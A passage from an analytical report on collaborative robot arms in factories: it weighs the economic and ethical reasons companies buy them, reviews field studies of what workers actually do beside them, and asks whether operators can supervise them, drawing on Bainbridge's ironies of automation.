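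This pressure comes from counting the wages saved but not the worker's other contributions, such as noticing a worn tool. Health benefits are also easy to leave out. In the 40% case, the company would have to value reduced strain at nearly €14,000 a year to bring the payback period down to three years. A company with good records of sick leave and compensation claims might be able to justify that figure, but it would be hard to justify for a manager who knows only that overhead drilling eventually hurts people.

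In a labour shortage, a cobot that does only part of a task can pay for itself without anyone leaving, because the company can immediately use the freed hours for a job it cannot fill in another department. But the Spanish figures above suggest that recruitment is a less common reason for using robots than labour costs, even among the larger companies, 20% of which cited it.

### Does a person with a cobot do better?

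The technical argument for keeping the person is that people and cobots work better together. Fournier, Jeoffrion and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Cobot collaboration's impact on success, time completion, errors, workload, gestures and acceptability*, tested part of this argument in a controlled experiment with 120 people. They randomly assigned 61 to work with another person and 59 to work with YuMi, a two-armed cobot made by ABB.

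Each participant worked with a human or robot partner to copy two models made of Duplo, large building bricks for children. The simple model had one level. The complex one had five, and participants had to answer addition problems while building it. The participant had three quarters of the bricks, and the partner had the rest. The robot used a camera to work out which brick to place next and displayed its choice on a screen. Human partners could talk to each other.

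Participants working with the cobot were more likely to finish with a perfect copy, but they took much longer. The type of partner accounted for about 59% of the variation in completion time and 23% of the variation in success. The number of misplaced bricks did not differ significantly. Fournier and colleagues suggest that people working with the cobot corrected more of their mistakes, which would explain why they finished with more perfect copies despite making as many errors.

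They also report fewer errors per minute with the cobot, but this is weak evidence of better work. If two groups make the same number of errors and one takes twice as long, the slower group makes half as many errors per minute. Errors per finished product would matter more to a factory.

Participants rated their workload on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire, which covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they thought they had done. The type of partner made no significant difference overall, but the cobot made the simple task feel more demanding and the complex one less demanding. This supports the idea that a robot can help when a person has a lot to think about, although part of the effect may come from the robot's slower pace.

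Software or vision faults affected 71% of the pairs that included the cobot. The researchers kept these pairs in the results because they considered faults a normal part of working with a developing technology. The faults lengthened the task and required extra arm movements, so a more reliable cobot would probably have been faster. But the participants, many of them students, may have been more patient than workers with a production target. Only 8% had worked with a robot before. Those who used the cobot rated the idea of working with one as easier and more enjoyable than the other participants did, but not more useful.

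Earlier experiments produced conflicting results, as Fournier and colleagues acknowledge. In their own 2022 experiment, they found more success and fewer errors with a cobot, but longer completion times and no significant change in workload. Mariscal and colleagues found longer times and more errors in 2023. In 2019, Fager and colleagues found no increase in time when a cobot replaced a human partner in preparing kits of parts, and Kildal and colleagues reported a lower workload. Differences between tasks and robots could easily explain these results, so averaging them would be of little use to a buyer.

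The 2024 experiment also did not test a person or a robot working alone, so it cannot show whether the pair outperforms either. Its comparison of two kinds of partner can help a company choose between a second worker and a cobot, but it does not show that the first worker is needed.

### The comparison a buyer needs

The pump housing example shows how much the missing comparison matters. Suppose each cell lasts eight years, so an €80,000 cell costs €10,000 a year plus €5,000 to run. A worker costs €45,000 a year, and one shift provides 1,600 working hours a year. With the assembly times given earlier and no extra time for the handover, the costs are as follows.

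| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Time per housing | Cost per housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | €45,000 | 80 seconds | €0.63 |
| Two workers | €90,000 | 40 seconds | €0.63 |
| Worker and arm, one shift | €60,000 | 30 seconds | €0.31 |
| Two arms, one shift | €30,000 | 65 seconds | €0.34 |
| Two arms, two shifts | €30,000 | 65 seconds | €0.17 |

A supplier could truthfully say that adding the arm cuts assembly time by 63% compared with one worker, from 80 seconds to 30, but the reduction is only 25% compared with two workers. The worker and arm together are also slightly cheaper per housing than two arms on one shift. But if the two arms can run unattended for a second shift, their cost per housing falls by half. Even if their running costs doubled, it would be about €0.23, while adding a second shift with another worker would lower the cost for the worker and arm only to about €0.27.

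The worker and arm are therefore the fastest arrangement here but not the cheapest. If contact-speed limits lengthened their cycle to 50 seconds, the cost would rise to €0.52 per housing. The result would also change if the arms kept dropping gaskets overnight, or if the factory needed more housings than two arms could make. A useful experiment for buyers would test all these arrangements on the same product, run long enough for faults to occur, and measure the cost per good part.

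Such comparisons are scarce in real factories too. *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces*, a comparative study of 15 Dutch companies, criticises earlier work for systematically overlooking performance.

### How the reasons combine

Most companies seem to buy a cobot because they want to do a task more cheaply or consistently, and a cobot looks easier to install than a conventional robot. Marketing contributes to that impression. Cobot makers interviewed by Callari and colleagues acknowledged that customers often expect true collaboration and may underuse or abandon the robot when they don't get it. A manager at a textile company told Curzi and colleagues that the makers promote features everyone wants, but that a cobot often turns out to be the wrong solution.

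Some companies buy a cobot before they have a clear use for it. An engineer told Callari and colleagues that a manager had found some money in the budget for one, and the team "just played with it for a while" until they saw what it could do. A payback calculation is unlikely to have prompted that purchase, though the company would presumably need one before placing a much larger order.

Technical problems and money then determine how far the project goes. Pailton Engineering, a British maker of steering systems, introduced its first cobot in 2026 for a process that hardens metal parts. It later had to re-engineer the installation extensively to improve the arm's accuracy and part loading, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Pailton Engineering expands factory automation with cobots and AI inspection systems* (2026). The company is nevertheless adding two more cobots, with the stated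 aims of efficiency and quality. Its managing director also says that the people who understand its products and processes are central to making the investment work. That is true of the engineering, but it does not mean that the cobots need a person in every cycle.

The benefits users report once a cobot is running may differ from the reasons for buying it. Hannover Messe's *Everything cool with colleague Cobot?* describes a survey in which 89% of cobot users reported measurable productivity gains, and about half of those surveyed put the gain at 10% to 25%. Better ergonomics also helped employees accept the robots. A 10% gain at a single €45,000 job would be worth only €4,500 a year, less than it costs to run the cell in the example above. Across a line of ten such jobs, it would be worth €45,000 a year and could pay for the cell in two years. A buyer cannot tell whether the investment was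 good without knowing how many people's work the percentage covers.

Overall, economic reasons explain cobot purchases best. Ethical reasons sometimes prompt a purchase, as with the solder and the overhead drilling, but more often they help win support for one that already makes financial sense. They seldom seem to decide whether the person stays. The clearest statement in favour of keeping people came from a factory automation manager, who told Curzi and colleagues that some tasks give workers a purpose and that giving those tasks to a more effective robot can be the wrong choice. In the interview, the manager does not mention any robot that the company rejected for this reason.

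## What workers actually do alongside cobots

If companies keep people in the process by design, many workers are likely to be partners who do part of the assembly themselves, and companies are likely to sometimes place them closer to the arm than output requires. If people remain only where full automation is impractical or too costly, workers are likely to mostly load parts, clear faults and do the few steps the arm cannot, and to work close to it only when the task requires it. If the partnership is mainly a marketing claim, there is likely to be little joint work even in the installations that cobot makers advertise.

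Observing workers can test the design view, under which their work would look different, but it cannot easily distinguish the economic view from the marketing view. A worker who refills a tray every half hour would fit both.

### How a cobot changed one welder's job

In *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022) describe a welder they call Margot, who works at a Danish company with fewer than 50 employees that rolls and bends metal profiles. When two of the researchers visited, she showed them how she makes metal rings and how she made them before the company bought a cobot.

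| Step | Before the cobot | With the cobot |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Margot lays four curved pieces on a round table, clamps them down and checks the gaps between them | Margot does the same, then checks the robot's settings on a tablet and presses start |
| Welding | Margot welds the pieces together at regular distances, turning the table by hand after each weld | The arm makes the welds in 60 to 90 seconds while Margot waits behind a curtain |
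| Unloading | Margot lifts off the finished ring and puts it in a rack | Margot does the same |

She still does the preparation and unloading, but the arm now does the welding she trained for. Welding these rings by hand takes considerable skill, because air holes inside a seam weaken it. Cheon and colleagues call her remaining steps "peripheral" and describe her new role as robot supporter.

That is mostly right, but the preparation involves more than loading. If the gap between two pieces is too wide, the weld will be weak however well the arm makes it, so Margot's judgment affects the quality of the ring. By the definitions used here, she is mainly an attendant who keeps a little of the partner's role. She is also in the loop, because if she left, the arm would finish the ring on the table within a minute and a half and then stop.

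Margot stands about three metres from the arm while it welds. The curtain protects her eyes from the arc, and the distance keeps her out of the fumes, which Luke, who cuts metal at the same company, calls one of the cobot's huge advantages. Her health therefore benefits from working away from the robot. The arm's ability to bump into people safely is of little use during the weld, when nobody is within reach. A conventional robot could presumably have done the welding in the same place, though it might have cost more or been harder to program.

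The waiting also gives the company a reason to change the job again. Suppose preparation and unloading take three minutes per ring and welding takes 75 seconds. Margot then spends 29% of her shift waiting. With a second table behind its own curtain, she could clamp one ring while the arm welded another, and output would rise by about 40%. But the arm would then be idle more than half the time, and the obvious next improvement would be to speed up the clamping or automate it.

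Luke's work follows the same pattern. He starts the plasma burner and the robot, waits while they cut, turns them off and removes the pieces.

### What the makers' customer stories describe

Most of the material Cheon and colleagues studied came from robot makers. They analysed 115 customer stories from 29 countries, 86 published by Universal Robots and 29 by Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes wheeled carriers instead of robot arms. They also attended 19 webinars, visited two factories and interviewed 14 people.

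Customer stories are better evidence of whether people and cobots work together than of how well cobots perform. They are poor evidence of performance because makers publish them to sell robots and the people quoted are mostly managers. But a maker with a good example of a person and a robot arm assembling the same part has every reason to publish it, so if such examples are rare even in these stories, they are probably rare elsewhere. Cheon and colleagues conclude that hands-on collaboration is rare.

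In one account, workers had sometimes missed screws because the holes in the housings were hard to see. A cobot now drives the screws, and the workers stand by in case it raises an alarm. Another company put its cobots behind plexiglass guards and light curtains. The robots run at full speed and slow to what the company calls a safe collaborative speed only when somebody opens a door or reaches in. They speed up again when the person leaves.

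A 3D printing company says its installation can run around the clock "without any human oversight" because staff can check through software whether each printer is working or idle. Since staff can still monitor the printers, the company presumably means that nobody has to be in the building. The collaborative robot's maker published this as a success, which suggests that at least some buyers prefer a robot that can be left alone to one that works with them.

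People in the industry told the researchers much the same. A marketing manager at a cobot maker said the company hadn't focused on the collaborative aspect. A sales manager there said a worker prepares the robot, loads the parts and checks the first two or three, and then "it can run for several hours without interruption". Dwight, a project engineer at a manufacturer with more than 2,000 employees, said most of its early cobot projects ended up as "a robot standing alone and handling parts", which a conventional robot could have done as well.

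Some workers took on more than loading. One operator with no background in robotics programmed the robot and inspected its products after three days' training. Cheon and colleagues found several such cases, but managers and makers tend to describe almost any new duty as more valuable than the old one, so it is hard to tell from the stories how common such cases are.

The interviews cover a narrower range of people than their number suggests. Eight of the 14 interviewees worked for one cobot maker, and a ninth worked for a company that makes grippers and other tools for robot arms. Only Margot and Luke were production workers, and managers arranged the researchers' contact with them. Cheon and colleagues think the managers' involvement matters little because Danish workplaces have flat hierarchies and employees feel free to speak. That may be too optimistic for a company of under 50 people,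 where a manager could easily guess who had complained. This is less of a concern for the account of Margot's job, because the researchers saw the work themselves.

### What "bounded collaboration" means

Cheon and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "bounded collaboration", meaning that the collaboration people expected from a technology appears only in part. The name alludes to Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason within the limits of the information they have. The researchers describe four forms of bounded collaboration.

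In one case, collaboration is symbolic. A managing director said his company had emphasised cooperation from the start to calm employees' fears. His remark is about how the company introduced the robot, not what anyone does with it.

In another case, the collaboration is hard to tell apart from ordinary machine work. Operators have always loaded machines, started them and checked the results, and they do the same with a cobot. The sales manager thought this was why customers rarely mention collaboration.

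Collaboration can also be sporadic and limited to secondary tasks, especially clearing faults. Dwight gave the best practical argument for working without a fence in such cases. If a cobot stops, an operator can step in, fix the problem and step out in 20 seconds, whereas opening and restarting a fenced cell takes two minutes. At ten stops per shift, that saves nearly 17 minutes, which is a good reason to do without a fence even if the person and the robot never work together during normal production.

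Workers and cobots may collaborate only in certain places and at certain times. At one factory, yellow and black lines on the floor mark the area where scanners slow the robot down when a worker is present. The worker and the robot have to adjust their movements to each other, mostly to stay out of each other's way.

The concept is useful because it covers what people do around the robot as well as with it, but it may be too broad. A mechanic who enters a fenced cell to free a jammed part also helps a robot occasionally with a secondary task, and few people would call that collaboration. The symbolic form isn't a way of working. A better way to judge the makers' claims is to ask which steps of the job the person still does and whether the robot needs that person in every cycle.

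### Interviews in the United States, Denmark and Sweden

Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?*, interviewed nine manufacturing experts in the United States. The experts said that workers interacted with most cobots only in simple ways, such as pressing start and stop buttons, and that companies seldom moved cobots flexibly between jobs. They also thought that closer collaboration required traditional robotics skills. Some companies may therefore use cobots as ordinary robots because their staff don't know how to set up closer collaboration, rather than because they considered and rejected it.

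*Safety First*, a follow-up by Siebert-Evenstone, Michaelis and colleagues, largely the same team, appears to draw on the same nine interviews, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It lists the experts interviewed as four application engineers, two automation managers, a technician, a college instructor and one operator, all men. The sample is good for learning how engineers plan a cobot installation, but it offers little evidence of what working in one is like.

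One of the automation managers described how a plant decides what to leave to a person. The robot needs small inserts in exactly the right position. An operator loads them by hand, does something else and returns about fifteen minutes later to add more. The engineers thoughtfully designed the loading point so that the operator could reach it without getting in the robot's way, but they gave the task to a person because a machine to feed and align the inserts would have cost too much.

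Two of the nine preferred to take people out of the process altogether. Their reasons included repetitive injuries, a serious concern, but one also said most owners would like robots to do everything because robots don't take smoking breaks or call in sick.

In the second half of 2019, researchers visited 15 Danish companies, looked at their 28 cobot installations and interviewed staff. Almost all the cobots were made by Universal Robots. Eight of the companies had fewer than 250 employees and four had more than 500. In every case, people interacted with the robot only before, between or after its sequences. They filled hoppers and trays, took out finished parts and watched for problems. The companies generally gave the robot as much of the job as they could get it to do.

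Two of these companies tried to automate the same kind of task, holding a steel part in a hydraulic bending machine. At one, small errors in position didn't matter, so the cobot took over the job from the operator. The other needed more precision and gave up after six months, leaving the job with the operator. Its engineers eventually noticed that the operator jiggled the part almost imperceptibly just before the bend, without being aware of it, to seat it more precisely. They thought they could teach the robot to do this with further testing, but that it would be much slower than the operator.

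For *Exploring the Capabilities of Industrial Collaborative Robot Applications*, Andersson, Granlund and colleagues interviewed managers and engineers at four companies in 2019. Only two had cobots in production, and two were still running pilots. One of the cobots in production had taken over a station where an operator lost time walking back and forth. The operator now worked at a separate station and supplied the cobot with parts. The cobot sometimes had to stop when the operator reached into its area.

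The same study describes a cobot that pressed buttons on the surrounding equipment with its arm, as a person would, because nobody had connected it to the line's control system. The robot kept working when the line stopped, and its arm could be in the way when a machine door closed. A worker at that station would have noticed that the line had stopped, although this was never listed as part of the job. Engineers can solve the problem by connecting the robot to the line, which again removes a reason to have somebody there.

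Workers may still think of a robot as a colleague even if they only load and restart it. Sauppé and Mutlu (2015) studied cobots, including Baxter, at three manufacturing sites. According to Cheon and colleagues' summary, the operators who used Baxter every day spoke of it as having "bad days", while managers and maintenance staff saw it as equipment.

### Counting German installations by level

Interviews can show that close collaboration is unusual, but they can't measure how often it happens. The best count comes from early German installations. Bauer, Bender and colleagues (2016) found about 50 robots working without fences in German industry and examined 25 of them in *Lightweight Robots in Manual Assembly*, a study from the Fraunhofer research organisation. They spoke to the users of 18 and relied on publications for the other seven.

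*Gestaltungsfragen der Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration* (Rally, 2021), a presentation by one of the 2016 study's co-authors, sorts the 25 installations into four groups. The cycle times below come from the 21 installations that the study describes individually.

| How the person and robot worked | Installations | Cycle times where described |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side in separate workspaces | 16 | 6 to 90 seconds, more than half of them 15 seconds or less |
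| In a shared workspace, taking turns | 4 | 20 to 90 seconds |
| In a shared workspace at the same time, on different parts | 3 | 30 to 45 seconds |
| On the same part at the same time | 2 | About 80 seconds |

The Fraunhofer researchers call the last group "collaboration", which corresponds to what this reference calls cooperation. The 2016 study reports only one genuine case in its summary but labels two in its individual descriptions. In at least 23 of the 25 installations, a person and a robot did not work on the same part together.

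In five installations, the robot moved small parts between trays by itself, and a worker came every 20 to 30 minutes to change the trays, which took about five minutes. At that rate, one person could look after four to six robots. In most of these jobs, workers had previously sat in one place and twisted their bodies every 15 seconds to move the parts by hand, so it is hard to argue that they lost anything valuable by not working more closely with the robot.

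In another installation, on a line that tested electronic control units, robots only loaded and unloaded the test stations. The company had designed a standard six-station layout that could run with two workers, one worker and two robots, or four robots and no workers. It planned from the start to use the same line in countries with high and low wages, with the number of workers depending on labor costs.

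A few installations do show a real division of labour. On a gearbox housing with 30 to 36 large screws, a worker started the screws by hand and then touched the robot, which tightened them while the worker prepared the next housing on a second table. This is close to the sequential version of the pump housing example. In a trial installation for valves, a robot stacked the parts and a worker screwed them together. The company said full automation would have cost too much and automatic screwdriving was very prone to faults.

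The study advised companies to start simply, with separate workspaces, and move towards collaboration as they gained experience. If many had done so, later fieldwork should have found more joint work. The Danish visits three or four years later found no joint work among 28 cobots. These were different companies in another country, so the finding doesn't prove that nobody progressed, but it gives no sign of a general move towards collaboration.

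### When the person and robot work on the same part

The two German exceptions came from car plants. In one, which was still a trial, workers joined an engine to a gearbox, with a combined weight of about 150 kilograms. Previously, one worker brought the gearbox with a lifting device while another steadied the hanging engine and turned it until the shaft slid into place. The robot took over the steadying and turning, and the remaining worker still brought the gearbox. The company wanted to improve ergonomics and to save one worker, because the job didn't keep two people busy.

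In the other, a robot took coolant tanks out of a large bin and handed each one to a worker, who installed it in the car. The robot chose the right variant and held it at a comfortable height, so the worker didn't have to bend into the bin and mix-ups were less likely. This was more a handover than joint assembly, which may be why the study's summary counted only one case.

STMicroelectronics describes another example, in which cobots hold car interior parts for operators to align. Cheon and colleagues cite a classification whose closest level of collaboration requires the robot and the person to work on the same workpiece in the same process. They give the example of a robot that turns an object while a person fastens screws into it.

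ZKW, an Austrian maker of vehicle lights, may be an exception to this pattern. The trade magazine New Business describes a cobot there that drives screws while a worker does her own tasks. She calls the two of them a good team and is glad she no longer turns the screws by hand. The company developed a way to detect dangerous situations involving the screw spindle, fingers and the light, so her hands evidently come close to the robot's work. But she and the cobot could work in parallel without working on the same part, and her praise appears in an article that is favourable to the technology.

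Except perhaps at ZKW, these tasks involve an object that is too large, awkward or hard to reach for one person to handle alone. The robot holds, turns or presents it, and the person does the part that needs sight and touch. In the engine example, which is the closest collaboration in the German study, the robot replaced one of the two people who had done the job together.

The robot also doesn't need to move far or fast. Under the safety limits calculated earlier, an arm that could trap a hand may have to slow from 1 m/s to 0.13 m/s, which adds almost seven seconds for every metre it travels. One metre of travel at the lower speed would lengthen an 80-second cycle by less than a tenth but more than double a six-second one. This would help explain why the two closest installations had cycles of about 80 seconds, while robots that moved small parts every few seconds worked by themselves, although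 two cases are far too few to establish a rule.

If this is right, companies have a practical reason to have a worker and a robot handle the same part when the task is slow and needs more than two hands. Such tasks are common in assembling cars and other large products, but less so in tending machines, packing and moving small parts, which many of the installations in these studies were bought to do.

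### How far these results apply

None of the researchers drew a random sample of cobot installations, so their results don't give a reliable percentage. Even random samples this small would give only a rough estimate. If two of 25 randomly chosen installations had a person and a robot working on the same part, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Finding none among 28, as in the Danish study, would still be compatible with a share of up to about 10%, or more if installations within the same company tend to be alike. Close collaboration could therefore exist in thousands of workplaces and still be absent from most of these studies.

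The concentration on Denmark and Universal Robots is another weakness. Denmark is a centre of cobot manufacturing, so researchers there can find companies easily, but its factories may not resemble those in China or Mexico. Universal Robots supplied three quarters of the customer stories and nearly all of the 28 cobots in the Danish visits, and a different arm might suit closer work with people better. The German study offers some reassurance because it deliberately included robots from KUKA, Bosch, ABB and Universal Robots, and most of those also worked separately from people.

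Most of this fieldwork took place between 2015 and 2021, before cobots with built-in AI vision and learned movements became widely available. More recent research has partly turned to other questions. *Drivers of Acceptance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Trinkwalder, 2025), for example, examines acceptance in healthcare manufacturing, but workers can accept a robot without sharing a task with it. The 2024 interviews by Callari and colleagues are the most recent evidence on how companies divide the work, and they still show robots mostly starting by taking over simple tasks from people.

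A newer robot arm that follows a part as somebody moves it could hold a ring at a convenient angle while Margot adjusted the gaps. That would be closer to collaboration than anything in the Danish studies. But a newer robot that can measure the gaps and clamp the four pieces itself could prepare the table without her.

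## Whether workers can oversee the robots they work with

If people stay in the process by design, we would expect companies to equip workers to supervise the robot by showing them what it is doing, training them to recognise its faults and letting them stop production. If people remain only where full automation is impractical or too costly, we would expect companies to pay for as much supervision as the likely faults justify, and workers to check less as the robot becomes more reliable. If the partnership is mainly a marketing claim, we would expect workers to be responsible for the robot on paper but lack something they need to supervise it.

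### What a worker needs

To supervise a robot, a worker needs information about its state. In the pump housing example, the arm logs a crooked screw as a good joint. Suppose a properly seated screw takes twelve turns and a crooked one jams after four. The worker can catch the fault only by seeing the number of turns, because a light that turns green whenever a screw is tight would come on in both cases.

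The worker must also know what four turns mean, have time to act before the housing leaves the factory, and have the authority to stop production even if the shift then misses its target.

The time a supervisor has to intervene depends on what is going wrong. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers the last 20 centimetres to a worker's hand in a fifth of a second, which is about how long a person takes to start reaching for a button. A bad joint, by contrast, may sit in a crate for hours before it ships. A supervisor can therefore realistically catch bad joints but not prevent most collisions.

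Safety functions such as force limits and monitored stops prevent collisions or make them harmless, and they act without the worker. The 17 certified functions that Universal Robots advertises are of this kind. They are good evidence that the arm can protect workers, but no evidence that anyone can supervise it, because an arm that stays within its force limits can still keep assembling pumps incorrectly.

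Workers supervising a robot can also catch some dangers that its safety functions don't detect, such as a sharper tool fitted by a colleague. A worker who knows the assumptions behind the safety assessment could notice the change and stop the job.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Supervising a machine that usually works was a problem long before cobots. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed it in process plants, such as chemical works, and on aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers often see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support. They then have two main duties, to watch the automatic system and to deal with its failures, and automation makes both harder.

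People are bad at monitoring when little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. It is also odd to install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator and then ask the operator to check them.

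Taking over is also difficult because physical skill and knowledge of the process fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Someone who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced again. People develop knowledge of the process only by using it and seeing the results.

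The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. A person called over by an alarm has no such preparation, and needs more skill than normal because the alarm usually means that something unusual has happened. An attendant stays in practice if the arm jams ten times a shift, but not if it jams twice a year. That is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

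Some of this argument applies less to cobots. Bainbridge wrote that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. A robot arm driving screws can nearly always stop safely, unlike an aircraft in flight, so nobody has to take the controls within seconds. Faults that the arm does not detect are still a problem. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an arm that records a jammed screw as a good joint gives no sign that anything went wrong.

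Later writers have questioned whether people are the weak point. Another paper called *Ironies of Automation*, a review in an IEEE journal, argues that removing operators does not remove human error, because people remain an integral part of any automated system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and describes variation in how people work as an indispensable asset. A good example is the Danish operator who unconsciously jiggled each steel part, a movement that a cobot did not match. People may be poor at watching for rare faults but very good at preventing them while doing the work themselves. This favours giving workers part of the task rather than a screen to watch.

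### Fifteen Dutch companies

Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues (2025), in *Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces*, looked for these problems by interviewing 16 managers and 20 operators at 15 Dutch manufacturers with roughly 7 to 140 employees. Each company had used its cobot in production for at least six months, and one for six years. Six of the cobots welded, four loaded and unloaded machines, and the other five greased, inspected, drilled, packed and assembled products.

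All the companies ran their cobots in much the same way. The operator put parts in fixed positions, chose or wrote a program and started the arm, which then repeated a short cycle by itself for five minutes to ten hours. Operators usually watched the first few parts and then left to do other work, have lunch or go home. Product variety increased at only two companies. Most used the cobot only for a few repeat products, because reprogramming it and making new holders took too long to be worthwhile for small orders.

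The operators mostly felt that their jobs had improved. The researchers asked them to sort cards naming 12 characteristics of motivating work, such as autonomy and variety, by whether each had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Of the 17 operators who answered, 13 reported increases and no decreases, three reported a mixture, and one reported two decreases and no increases. Fifteen operators reported more specialisation, 14 more problem-solving and 12 more job complexity.

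Some of these gains came from the cobot's faults. Problem-solving increased because the arms caused considerably more technical trouble than manual work had. Feedback about how the work was going, which matters most for supervision, was unchanged for 15 of the 17 operators, and the explanation was that the cobot gave them none.

#### Awareness

At nine of the 15 companies, operators became less aware of what the cobot was doing. They checked less often whether it was still running, or inspected fewer of its products. One operator, whose cobot loaded and unloaded a machine, measured a part at 11:00, another at 15:00 and a third at 16:30 before going home.

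Checking less can be reasonable when a process has been stable for months, since inspecting every part may waste time. But occasional checks are much better at finding lasting faults than occasional bad parts. Suppose the arm in the pump housing example finished a housing every 30 seconds and its worker checked only at those three times. A lasting fault that began just after the first check could affect 480 housings before the second. If one housing in a hundred were bad at random, the three checks would miss all the bad ones on 97% of days.

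At the other six companies, operators also left the cobot but kept checking as much as before. Some had to finish every product by hand or follow a company inspection rule. Others stayed close enough to see or hear it, or regularly walked past it, especially if it was prone to errors.

#### Complacency

Complacency here means relying on a machine without considering that it might fail. Every operator made at least one assumption that could lead to it, usually that if the first few parts were right, the rest would be too. An operator of an assembly cobot said that with the right configuration, "nothing can go wrong". The researchers counted complacency as present unless operators qualified such assumptions, for example by mentioning the cobot's technical limits. By this measure, they found it at eight companies.

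Operators at the other seven added qualifications, mostly because of earlier experience with robots. One who worked with a welding cobot said, "I have seen robots do weird things over time."

The two findings suggest that knowing a robot can fail is not enough to keep someone watching it. At four companies, operators expressed doubts about the cobot but became less aware of it. At three others, they trusted it without reservation but kept up their checks. The numbers are small, but having work that brings operators back to the products seems to help more than being sceptical. Only three of the 15 companies had neither reduced awareness nor complacency.

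One welding operator said that the cobot's safety "also lowers some consciousness because you rely on the fact", and added that it was not a dangerous machine. That may be true of the arm's movements, but an arm that moves safely can still make a bad weld, and someone who feels safe beside the machine may pay less attention to both the arm and the weld.

#### Performance

Quality or consistency improved in some respect at 12 companies, with up to 2% fewer defects. But at seven companies, operators inspected fewer products, so mistakes were more likely to go unnoticed. At two companies, defects increased because the operator was too far from the cobot.

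At five companies, the cobot took longer to handle products than the previous arrangement. Including idle time, Wolffgramm and colleagues found that productivity was lower at eight companies, higher at three and mixed at two, and they could not tell at the remaining two. One welding cobot was three times as fast as manual welding. At five companies, however, cobots regularly sat idle because operators noticed too late that they had stopped.

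The managers mostly considered their cobots worthwhile, even though this looks like a failure of supervision. The arms could work in the evening, and operators could do something else during the day. One packing operator described standing at the machine throughout a large batch as wasted time. When a company buys a cobot to free its operator, part of the benefit is not having to watch it, and an occasional hour when the cobot sits idle may cost less than paying someone to watch it. This fits the economic view well but the design view poorly, because few of the companies seem to have planned how the operator would keep track of the cobot.

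The study has important limits. The companies were a convenience sample, the interviewees had to remember how they worked before the cobot arrived, and nobody measured their attention or the machines' downtime. All the cobots ran autonomously, so the results might not apply when a worker and a robot handle the same part. The researchers also say they often see similar behaviour among operators who look after several computer-controlled machine tools. The problem may therefore come from running machines unattended in general, and the lack of a fence may be the main difference when the machine is a cobot.

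Wolffgramm and colleagues recommend close monitoring, ideally by one person who oversees several cobots, and suggest that people in sheltered employment could do this. They also want companies to develop installations in which operator and cobot depend on each other more. The first suggestion might create useful jobs, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to it. Somebody who only watches several reliable arms will probably stop noticing them too. The job would work better if it included inspecting parts, changing tools and refilling trays, and if the arms raised an alarm whenever they stopped.

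### What injuries can show

Wolffgramm and colleagues warn that running a cobot unattended and without a fence increases the risk of injury to operators and passers-by. They infer this from how the companies ran their cobots, since interviewees described defects and stoppages but no accidents.

Safety researchers have given similar warnings. For *Working safely with collaborative robots*, Amin, Cockburn and colleagues (2022) reviewed research and industry documents for an Australian government safety centre and interviewed manufacturers, users and other specialists. Most of the risks they identified were physical, including collisions, pinch points, debris, loss of control over the robot's movement and lack of focus, but they also noted psychological risks such as mental strain. A company can use this list to decide what to prepare for, but not to judge how often each harm occurs or whether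 a more attentive worker would have prevented it.

To answer the last question, an investigator has to establish which protection failed. Suppose the screwdriving arm crushes a worker's finger because somebody raised its speed limit to meet a target. The safety function was wrongly set, and closer attention from the worker would hardly have helped, since a fifth of a second is too little time to react. If the arm stays within its limits but its bare screwdriver bit cuts the worker, the tool was wrongly assessed. If a technician reaches in to free a jammed screw and a colleague restarts the arm, the cause may be the restart procedure, poor communication or both. Recording all three accidents as "struck by robot" would leave out the information most useful for preventing another.

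Injury records also miss most failures of supervision, because a mistake such as a badly fastened pump cover injures nobody in the factory. The effects of inattention appear instead in scrap figures, customer complaints or warranty claims. At the Dutch companies, the consequences people could identify were extra defects and lost time.

Severe-injury records also leave out minor injuries. American employers must tell the federal safety agency, OSHA, about work injuries that lead to hospital admission, amputation or the loss of an eye. A force-limited arm that works as intended should cause at most a bruise, so even frequent bumps would not appear in these records. Few entries could mean that the arms are safe, but would not show that anyone supervises them well.

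Cobots are also hard to distinguish from other robots in accident records. Amin and colleagues found the boundary between cobots and industrial robots unclear, both in definitions and in how companies use them. A record that lists only a "robot", or even its model number, does not show how the company used it. A useful record would also include the safety method, the tool, the speed setting and what the injured person was doing. Without these details, a comparison of injury rates for cobots and other robots would partly reflect differences in the jobs companies give them.

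### Remote workers who rescue failed picks

Some warehouse robots wait for a person when they have trouble picking up an item. A robot arm picking from a bin may be unable to tell two overlapping packages apart, or its gripper may keep slipping. It then sends a picture to a remote worker, who marks where to grip or tells the robot to skip the item. The worker may be in another building, but is more firmly in the loop than many people who stand beside a robot, because the pick cannot proceed without their decision.

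This arrangement avoids much of what Bainbridge worried about. The worker does not have to watch for rare events, because the robot alerts them when it needs help. A mistake usually delays one item, so the worker has less need to know the full state of the warehouse. Because one person can handle requests from many robots, they keep practising even when each robot seldom fails.

How many robots one person can support depends on how often the robots need help and how long each call takes to resolve. If a robot attempts 600 picks an hour while running and needs help with 2% of them, the failure rate Xiaomi reported for its sorting humanoids in July, it makes 12 calls per hour of running. If calls take 15 seconds on average to resolve, those 12 take three minutes, so one person could in theory support about 20 robots.

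In practice, calls bunch together and robots have to wait. If calls arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing calculation gives the following averages.

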